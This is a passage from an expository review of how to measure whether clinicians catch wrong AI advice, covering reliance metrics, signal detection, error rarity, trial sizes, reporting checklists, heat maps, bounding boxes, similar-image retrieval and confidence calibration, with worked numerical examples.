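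Gegoff and colleagues ran part of the six-condition design with 193 students and members of the public, who chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of software. Some saw a fuller explanation that showed the factors in the software's calculation, so they could see if one had been left out. Participants accepted a correct recommendation, and correctly judged the information behind it, in 94% of trials with the fuller explanation, compared with 88% without it. The fuller explanation didn't help them reject wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Everyone saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than none.

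A study with six experimental conditions can test each doctor under several of them, using different patients, so it needs fewer doctors. But an obviously poor explanation for one patient may make the doctor distrust a good one for the next.

### Accuracy and override rates

The simplest measure is accuracy when the AI is wrong, meaning the share of those cases in which the clinician's final answer is right. It is of little use without clinicians' accuracy on the same cases without AI. In a chest X-ray experiment in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists wrongly reported an abnormality in 80.5–86.0% of cases when the AI wrongly reported one. They did so in 51.4% of cases without AI, so the AI accounts for roughly 30 percentage points. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 20.7–33.0% of the abnormalities, compared with 2.7%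 without AI, so nearly all of those misses are attributable to the AI.

If clinicians would nearly always fail unaided, bad advice can hardly make them do worse. This floor effect may complicate the results of a dermatology study that Nagendran and colleagues cite, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice.

AI systems also tend to make real errors on cases that people find hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets, four of them from dermatology or colonoscopy. For cases where one person disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they checked the answer of a second person who had seen no advice. The second person gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Counting every agreement with a wrong AI as over-reliance would therefore attribute to the AI many mistakes that people make independently. Experimenters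 can avoid this by choosing at random which advice to falsify, but their planted errors will then probably be easier to catch than real ones.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians decide against. It suits dosing, where there may be no agreed right answer, but it doesn't show why clinicians overrode the advice or what treatment they chose instead. A related measure, the agreement fraction, is how often the final decision matches the AI's, and another, the switch fraction, is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither of these two measures accounts for whether the AI was right.

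### Proposals for measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure the two halves separately. Raees and Papangelis compare several ways of doing so, based on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong. Two of the approaches, which they call the traditional and appropriateness views, classify responses to wrong advice differently:

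| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, counts only cases where the clinician and the AI start on opposite sides of the right answer. It produces two scores:

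- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice
- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people whose own answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the advice was wrong, but people whose own answer was wrong adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. Part of people's apparent skill at resisting bad advice may therefore be a general reluctance to change their minds.

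These scores improve on plain agreement, but relative self-reliance ignores clinicians who start with a wrong answer. It therefore leaves out a junior doctor who doesn't know the drug, though she may need protection most. The scores also count harmless and deadly mistakes equally. Raees and Papangelis find no consensus on which measures to use, and 20 of their 22 experiments tested novices, so it is unclear how well the scores work for clinicians.

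### Weight of advice, gaze and ratings

The weight of advice is the change in a clinician's dose divided by the gap between the first dose and the advised dose, so a dangerous change can produce a small weight if the gap is large. Suppose a doctor plans 50 ml of fluid per hour for a patient with a weak heart, the AI recommends 1,050 ml, and she settles on 200. She has quadrupled her own dose, and over twelve hours the patient will receive 2.4 litres instead of 0.6. Yet her weight of advice is only 150/1,000, or 0.15, which could be mistaken for healthy scepticism. A colleague with a similar patient also plans 50 ml, sees a recommendation of 100 and chooses 90. His weight is 40/50, or 0.8, although he has added only 40 ml per hour.

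The measure is also undefined when the advised dose equals the first dose, and unstable when they are close. Reporting the change in dose avoids these problems but can make it unclear how much the advice influenced clinicians. In the mock ward, clinicians changed vasopressor doses much more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but changed fluid doses only half as much (40 ml per hour against 80). To assess safety, researchers would do better to report how many final doses fell outside a range that specialists had agreed in advance.

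Eye tracking can show that a doctor never looked at an explanation, which means it can't have helped her, but if she did look, it may have informed, misled or merely distracted her. The equipment also fails often, as it did for half of the doctors in the mock ward. Asking doctors to think aloud reveals more of their reasoning, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that talking can change how people approach the task. Gegoff and colleagues suggest hiding details until the participant uncovers them, so that researchers can at least record what each person chose to read.

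Self-rated usefulness is easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some subjective ratings. Ratings may indicate whether clinicians would tolerate a system, but they are poor evidence of whether clinicians detect unsafe advice, because a doctor misled by a persuasive explanation doesn't know it and may rate that explanation highly. Trust has a similar weakness. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment trusted the more reliable software more, but the fuller explanation didn't raise their trust even though it improved some of their decisions.

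### Separating detection from suspicion

A higher override rate can mean that doctors have become better at recognising unsafe advice, or only that they have become more suspicious of all advice. Signal detection theory separates the two. Imagine that every recommendation gives the doctor some degree of unease, more on average when it is unsafe, and that she stops any recommendation above her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average unease for unsafe and safe advice, in standard deviations. Her bias, *c*, describes how high she sets the threshold. With *z* converting a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the formulas are:

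*d*′ = *z*(unsafe advice stopped) − *z*(safe advice stopped)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(unsafe advice stopped) + *z*(safe advice stopped)]

For the mock ward, *z*(0.83) is 0.95 and *z*(0.29) is −0.55, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.5. A *d*′ of 0 would mean that doctors stopped safe and unsafe advice equally often. The bias is about −0.2, a slight tendency to stop advice. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a "hit", so the same tendency would be +0.2 in their papers. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats 38 doctors as one and assumes the safety labels are correct.

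Doctors with this same sensitivity could produce very different override rates by moving their threshold:

| Threshold | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | Stops that hit unsafe advice, if 1 in 3 is unsafe | Stops that hit unsafe advice, if 1 in 100 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 90% | 41% | 52% | 2% |
| As in the mock ward | 83% | 29% | 59% | 3% |
| Less suspicious | 45% | 5% | 82% | 8% |

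If a new explanation moved doctors from the middle row to the top row, they would override unsafe advice 90% of the time instead of 83%, but they would be no better at telling good doses from bad ones. The extra caution might still be worthwhile where unsafe advice is very dangerous, but a hospital could probably achieve it more easily by telling doctors to be suspicious of the AI's advice.

When Berger and colleagues applied signal detection to their datasets, they found that people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and rejected too much advice overall. They found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination when the AI's advice came with an explanation. In the pooled data, people followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice when it opposed their own judgement, which implies a *d*′ of only about 0.4. This isn't directly comparable with the mock ward's *d*′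 of 1.5, because it covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and the wrong advice did not involve extreme doses.

### When unsafe advice is rare

One in three recommendations in the mock ward was unsafe. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system with that error rate, so the last column of the table is closer to practice. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the mock ward would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

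Doctors who stop hundreds of safe doses to catch eight unsafe ones will probably become less suspicious. If they stopped only 5% of safe doses, they would avoid about 240 unnecessary interruptions per 1,000 patients but let through roughly four more unsafe doses. That would be worthwhile only if missing an unsafe dose were less than about 60 times as bad as stopping a safe one, and a potentially fatal overdose is worse than that.

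The best evidence that rarity affects experts comes from a study in which Evans and colleagues hid 100 mammograms among routine screening cases over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the workload. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during routine screening.

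False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), which fits a higher threshold for reporting cancer, although the difference could have been due to chance. By the formula above, *d*′ was also lower in the clinic (about 1.4 against 1.8), so the radiologists may have searched less thoroughly too, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, and the radiologists were looking for tumours rather than mistakes in AI advice.

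Rare errors can also lead people to check less, because checking seldom finds any. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants with the fuller explanation rejected 76% of wrong recommendations when the software was right 65% of the time, but 65% when it was right 90% of the time. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, because the overall test for an interaction between reliability and explanation was not significant (p = 0.12).

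Together, these results suggest that experiments in which a quarter or a third of the advice is wrong overstate how much clinicians would catch in practice. Adding a second reader may not fully solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of blood-cell image labelling, warns that people who all see the rare cases infrequently can make the same errors. It also tests whether including more of the rare cells in labellers' feedback changes their decisions. Hospitals could try something similar by regularly showing clinicians planted examples of bad advice.

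### How many trials it takes

To test whether a difference as small as the one between the mock ward's junior and senior doctors (79% against 83%) is real, researchers need the following number of unsafe trials in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 1,500 unsafe trials per group. The mock ward had 76 in total, enough to reliably detect only a gap of nearly 30 points or more.

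Even 1,500 is too few if doctors contribute more than one trial each, because a doctor who catches one bad dose is more likely to catch the next. Researchers correct for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of unsafe trials per doctor and ρ is the correlation between one doctor's decisions. With two trials per doctor and a ρ of 0.2 (an invented but plausible value), each group would need 1,800 trials, or 900 doctors. With ten unsafe trials per doctor, each group would need only about 420 doctors, but each doctor would also need perhaps twenty or more safe cases to keep the system believable. Few studies of clinicians are nearly this large, so a finding of no significant difference between two groups often doesn't rule out a difference large enough to matter to patients.

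### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, set out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies of AI advice in live care. An international group of 151 experts helped develop its 27 items, 17 of which are specific to AI. The guideline treats clinicians as study participants alongside patients, because their experience and other characteristics can affect how well a system works. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained the clinicians, how often the clinicians agreed with the AI, when and why they did not follow its advice, and whether they changed their minds because of it.

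A separate item covers the AI's significant errors, including their frequency, apparent causes and possible effects on patients. But no item explicitly covers how many of those errors the clinicians caught, so researchers could follow the whole checklist without reporting a detection rate. The experts also left out trust and interpretability because they knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. They made comparison groups optional, which is reasonable for a small early study, but without one it is hard to know whether the AI caused a clinician's mistake.

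Vasey and colleagues stress that following the checklist doesn't make a study well designed, and researchers have often reported less than it requires. In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) scored 19 studies and found that they met, on average, 30.3% of the AI-specific requirements and 84.7% of the generic ones. None of the studies cited the guideline, though some were published before it.

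According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol for larger trials and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including an analysis of error cases. The review also urges radiotherapy researchers not to wait until they have established a model's predictive accuracy before documenting how clinicians review and override its recommendations.

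## Visual explanations: heat maps, marked regions and similar images

AI systems that read X-rays or photographs of moles usually explain their advice visually, with a heat map laid over the image, a box around the suspected finding, or similar images from other patients. A doctor can take in any of these within seconds and compare it with what she sees herself. But each gives her different information about the model, so each can reveal only some of its mistakes.

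### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), is one of the most widely used ways of making heat maps. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image in many layers. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and those in the last layers to larger patterns, such as parts of an object. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The rest of the network turns these grids into a score for each diagnosis.

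Grad-CAM works backwards from the score:

1. Choose the diagnosis to explain, such as pneumonia, and take the network's raw score for it, *y*.
2. For each square (*i*, *j*) of each feature map *A*ₖ, calculate how much *y* would change if the value in that square rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
3. Average the gradients over all *Z* squares of a feature map to get a single weight for that map: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
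4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and set anything negative to zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).
5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the original image and colour it in.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, one for cloudy texture (weight 0.6) and one for sharp edges (weight −0.2). In a square over the lower right lung, their values are 5 and 2, so the square scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.6 and appears hot. In a square over the collarbone, the values are 0 and 4, so it scores −0.8. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so this square stays blank.

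Because the method sets negative values to zero, a doctor can't tell from the map whether an area counted strongly against pneumonia or had no effect. The map is also coarse. In some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 squares. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be 2.5 cm across, wider than many early lung cancers.

A doctor can use a heat map to see that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. If the map for pneumonia is hot over the shoulder, for example, she has reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the map doesn't show how the model interpreted the hot area, so she can't use it to detect a misreading there. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which the hot area covers a cat, and note that it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Similarly, a map could be hot over a cloudy area of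 lung that the model labels as pneumonia when the cloudiness is fluid from a failing heart.

The model can also rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to be in the same place as the disease. Suppose a model for detecting collapsed lungs has learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat them. The map will highlight the collapsed lung because the drain is there, and the problem may go unnoticed until the model misses a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

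### How boxes and similar images work

A box or outline marks where a suspected abnormality lies. Developers can train a model on boxes radiologists have drawn, so that it outputs a box's coordinates along with its diagnosis. They can also derive a box from a heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every area above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected one.

A box is easier to check than a heat map because it marks one definite finding. If a radiologist sees a box around a place where two blood vessels cross, she can dismiss it. She still doesn't know what about the region led to the AI's diagnosis, though. And if the AI missed a cancer, there is usually no box to check.

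To find similar images, software passes the patient's image through a network and takes the values from one of the late layers. These values form a long list of numbers called an embedding. The software has already computed embeddings for a library of images with known diagnoses, and it compares the new one with each of them, often using the cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

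Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists treated as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The doctor then sees the library images with the highest similarity, along with their diagnoses.

The usefulness of similar images depends on which images the software can choose from. Suppose the AI diagnoses melanoma and the software shows the doctor the five most similar images, whatever their diagnosis. If three of them are harmless moles, she has evidence against the advice. If the software can show only melanomas, she will see five melanomas whether her patient has one or not, though she might still notice that they look nothing like her patient's mole. Similar images are least helpful when two diseases look alike, or when the software matches images on an irrelevant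 feature, such as a ruler in the photograph.

| Explanation | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The model relied on an irrelevant area | The model misread the relevant area |
| Box | The supposed finding is a normal structure | The model missed a finding, so there is no box |
| Similar images | The nearest cases look different or have other diagnoses | The patient has a different disease that looks the same |

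*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but it didn't let them evaluate the system's logic for classifying the cancer.

### Heat maps for a deliberately biased model

Selvaraju and colleagues found that a sharper version of their heat maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answer. If clinicians could do this with medical images, heat maps would be a useful safeguard against biased models.

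Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, in an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who came from 13 US states according to The Hospitalist. Each clinician viewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) and recommended treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

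Some predictions came from a standard model with reasonable accuracy, and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
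|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | about −9 |

The last figure comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points of lost accuracy, about a fifth, and Healthcare Dive reports that this gain was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have recovered all 11.3 points if they had noticed the flaw every time and ignored the model.

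Jabbour's study tests explanations much better than the mock-ward study, in which the explanations were the same for safe and unsafe doses. In Jabbour's study, the explanation contained the flaw, and a comparison group saw the same advice without the explanation. Jabbour's team covered roughly four of the six conditions that Nagendran and colleagues proposed. They did not test misleading explanations, which might have made the results worse.

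Jabbour's explanation for the maps' small effect is that a clinician has to understand both the map and what it is communicating. Here, the clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, decide to give the model's prediction no weight, and then diagnose the patient without help. Nothing on the map showed that the model was relying on age. Pneumonia is also more common in old people, so the biased predictions may often have looked plausible.

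A strange map is also weak evidence of a fault if good models produce strange maps too. In the breast imaging study *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, the model relied mainly on the zone where a tumour met the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists focused on the lesion itself. They found the maps unintuitive at first and rated a map on its own as the least useful form of help. A map alone didn't improve their accuracy, but a map combined with the model's certainty did. A doctor who often sees strange maps alongside correct diagnoses may reasonably learn to ignore their strangeness. With only nine cases, the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had little chance to learn what a normal map looked like.

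### Better accuracy without better detection

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found a larger benefit. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with an AI score for each. About half of the radiologists also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with the maps and 79.1% without. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the benefit in Jabbour's experiment was smaller because the clinicians there also saw biased models, which may have reduced their trust in the AI.

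But the gain came from accepting correct advice more often:

| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Judging by its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, with two missed lesions and three false alarms. The fall from 57.7% to 50.8% is therefore based on very few images and could easily be due to chance. With heat maps, the average radiologist overruled about four fewer correct predictions over the 50 X-rays and caught about 0.3 fewer errors, so accuracy rose even though radiologists were, if anything, slightly worse at stopping wrong advice.

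The maps look slightly better under signal detection theory. By the formulas in the previous section, *d*′ rises from about 0.8 to 0.9 with the maps, and the bias *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.45. The radiologists may have become a little better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the clearer change is that they became more willing to accept the AI's answer. Even so, both groups found 90.4% of lesions overall.

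The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 48 factory workers who checked photographs of circuit boards, and there the heat maps did help them catch the AI's mistakes. Workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with a heat map and 86.4% without one. The most likely reason is that a worker who looks at the highlighted part of a circuit board can usually see whether a component is missing, while a radiologist can look at a faint shadow on a lung and still not know what it is.

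Heat maps have not always improved accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

In most of these experiments, clinicians saw the map and the diagnosis together, so it is hard to tell which one influenced them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the heat map first. In their study, 94 radiographers and radiography students looked for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands, helped by an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When the AI was wrong, 62.3% of the participants' answers were right before any help, 58.8% after the heat map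 and 57.5% after the AI's diagnosis. Most of this small fall happened before they saw the diagnosis.

The same pattern was clearer on examinations that showed an abnormality. Accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heat map, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Perhaps a vague map, or one that highlights the wrong area, leads people to doubt an abnormality they had already found. But each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% used a phone, so these figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a hospital.

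### Boxes around wrong findings

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, offers only weak evidence that drawing a box around a supposed abnormality makes a false alarm easier to reject. The box should help because it shows the radiologist exactly which shadow to examine. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with AI results that the researchers had made up. Boxes marked the supposed abnormalities only in the last session.

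When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time without a box and 80.5% with one, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.19). The analysis included five radiologists and eight such X-rays, so the box changed about two decisions out of 40. The rate was also 80.5% in another session, in which the researchers had told the radiologists that the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. This suggests that worries about disagreeing with the AI on record may matter as much as the box.

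When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, the radiologists missed it 33.0% of the time in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session with them (p = 0.04). But these X-rays had no box in either session, because the AI had found nothing to mark. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, so they had more attention for the images without boxes. Familiarity is at least as plausible, since the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The result is also based on just four X-rays, or 20 decisions per session.

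A larger experiment, with 220 US physicians, compared boxes with similar images. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had proposed. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, so both were probably clearer than a real system's would be.

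| Physicians' correct diagnoses | Box | Similar image |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes had a statistically clear benefit when the advice was right. Any difference when the advice was wrong was uncertain, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Physicians agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, even when it was wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. They also spent less time on the advice with boxes (about 19 seconds per case) than with similar images (about 23 seconds).

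The similar images could do little to expose errors in this experiment because they always illustrated the AI's own diagnosis, so physicians never saw a close match with a different disease. The experiment also had no group without explanations. Still, both formats were far from reliable safeguards, since physicians reached the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice.

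### Trust and confidence in melanoma diagnosis

Visual explanations look better on other measures. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues tested an AI that supported its diagnoses with the kinds of visual characteristics dermatologists use. The explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. In a second melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found that overall accuracy improved.

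In the first study, the researchers also examined whether clinicians trusted the AI more when its reasons matched their own. They measured the overlap between the clinician's and the AI's lists of characteristics with the Sørensen–Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared characteristics divided by the combined length of the two lists. If the clinician lists three characteristics, the AI lists two, and one is on both lists, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Trust rose with overlap, but the correlation was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

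We can learn very little about detection from this result, because Chanda and colleagues calculated it only for images where the clinician and the AI agreed. If the AI was wrong about one of those images, the clinician had usually made the same mistake, and matching reasons would only have reassured her. Higher confidence and higher overall accuracy are just as hard to interpret without separate figures for right and wrong advice.

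Explanations don't reliably raise trust either. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

### Sending the clinician back to the image

A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model. Another kind of explanation tells clinicians which areas to check themselves. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested this second kind with 56 medical students, residents and attending physicians. Each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was right for 18 of the X-rays and wrong for six.

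Half of the participants could open an "evidence card" that named a region to check and signs to look for there, such as blunting of the sharp angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card contained no heat map, similar image, confidence score or further diagnosis. The other participants saw the same screen without the card.

When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times without it. They also spent longer on the X-ray itself (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26). Both effects were smaller when the advice was right, as one would hope. However, every participant received wrong advice on the same X-rays, so this difference may have arisen because those images were harder to read. The comparison between participants with and without the card is more reliable, because both groups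 saw the same images with the same advice.

The evidence that this extra looking led people to reject more wrong advice is weak. Participants with the card correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Han and colleagues report this difference descriptively and do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Each group made only about 168 decisions on wrong advice, so the difference amounts to roughly nine decisions. Participants guessing at random in this yes-or-no task would have rejected about half of the wrong recommendations.

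The researchers also recorded whether participants took any visible step to check the advice, such as zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. Participants accepted wrong advice without a visible check in 31.0% of cases with the card and 37.5% without it. They checked and rejected wrong advice in 25.0% of cases with the card and 17.3% without it. The study's design slightly favours the card in these figures, because opening it counted as a check and only one group could do so. The figures also imply that more than half of the correct rejections in each group came without a recorded check. Those participants may have seen what they needed by looking at the X-ray, which the eye tracker would detect but the record of clicks would not.

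The card might work better for more experienced users, because a prompt to inspect the angle of the diaphragm is of limited use to someone who can't yet recognise an abnormal angle. Of the 28 participants who had the card, 15 were students, compared with 11 of the 28 who didn't have it.

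## Probabilities and confidence scores as explanations

In the breast imaging study, heat maps alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but heat maps combined with the model's certainty did. A percentage is quick to read, and most diagnostic models already compute one. Clinicians could check low-confidence cases carefully and accept the rest if the score were reliably low whenever the advice was wrong, but often it isn't, and clinicians don't always respond to it as designers hope.

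### What the number refers to

A number shown with AI advice can mean several different things:

| Type of number | Example | What a clinician might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the diagnosis is right | Pneumonia, 62% | This case needs a closer look |
| Spread over several diagnoses | Pneumonia 62%, heart failure 30%, chronic lung disease 8% | Heart failure is the main alternative |
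| Predicted outcome | Risk of death, 18% | How ill the patient is |
| Range around a dose | 0.05 to 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute | How precisely the model can pin down the dose |

A predicted risk is easy to mistake for a level of confidence. A melanoma risk of 4% means the AI is 96% confident that the growth is harmless, not that it is unsure. If the growth is a melanoma, the AI has made a very confident error. A predicted risk of death also doesn't show whether a treatment is right, since very sick patients are at high risk even on the best treatment.

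Dose ranges are ambiguous in another way. A wide range may mean that the model's estimate of the best dose is uncertain, which is a reason for caution, or that every dose in the range should work about equally well, which is reassuring. A doctor who doesn't know which meaning the designers intended could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### A warning more than a reason

A clinician can check a reason against the patient. If the AI diagnoses pneumonia and cites a cloudy area in the lower right lung, a doctor can look there and disagree. If it reports only "Pneumonia, 62%", she has no specific finding to check. The argument for explanations requires that they show clinicians the flaws in bad advice, and a single probability can't do that. At most, it prompts her to look for a flaw herself, and she still needs the knowledge and time to find it. Probabilities for several diagnoses are a little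 closer to a reason, because she can order a test to distinguish between, for example, pneumonia and heart failure.

Like the mock ward's Q-value and mortality explanations, the number also usually comes from the same model estimates as the advice. An image-reading network gives each diagnosis a raw score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

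Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease become 84%, 11% and 4%. If the model scores pneumonia highly only because the patient is 85, like the biased model in Jabbour's experiment, the percentage will be high for the same reason. The percentages must also add up to 100% across the diagnoses the model covers. If the patient has a collapsed lung, the model will still divide 100% among these three diseases, and it may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

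### Calibration and its limits

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers check this by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and counting the right answers in each band.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients. It gives 800 of the diagnoses with 95% confidence, and 40 of these are wrong. It gives the other 200 with 60% confidence, and 80 of these are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores can help a clinician choose which cases to recheck. If she rechecks only the low-confidence cases, 40% of the diagnoses she reviews will be wrong, compared with about 12% if she picked cases at random. But she will miss the 40 errors the model made with 95% confidence. If she recognises 80% of the errors she reviews, she will catch 64 of the 120, or just over half.

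Calibration also treats all errors as equal. The 40 errors she never looks at could include most of the dangerous ones.

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful warning either. A model that gave all 1,000 of these diagnoses with 88% confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, since 880 of them are right, but the score would not help anyone decide which cases to recheck.

Now suppose that a hospital uses the first model on patients unlike those in its training data. The model makes more mistakes but displays the same confidence as before:

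| Displayed confidence | Diagnoses | Errors, familiar patients | Errors, unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 160 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 100 |
| Most errors that rechecking the 60% group can catch | | 80 of 120 (67%) | 100 of 260 (38%) |

Nothing on the screen would alert the clinician to the change. She would still recheck 200 cases and find slightly more errors than before, but the number she missed would quadruple.

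The expected calibration error is a common measure of this problem. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each confidence band. It is zero for the familiar patients. For the unfamiliar ones it is 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.14, an average gap of 14 percentage points.

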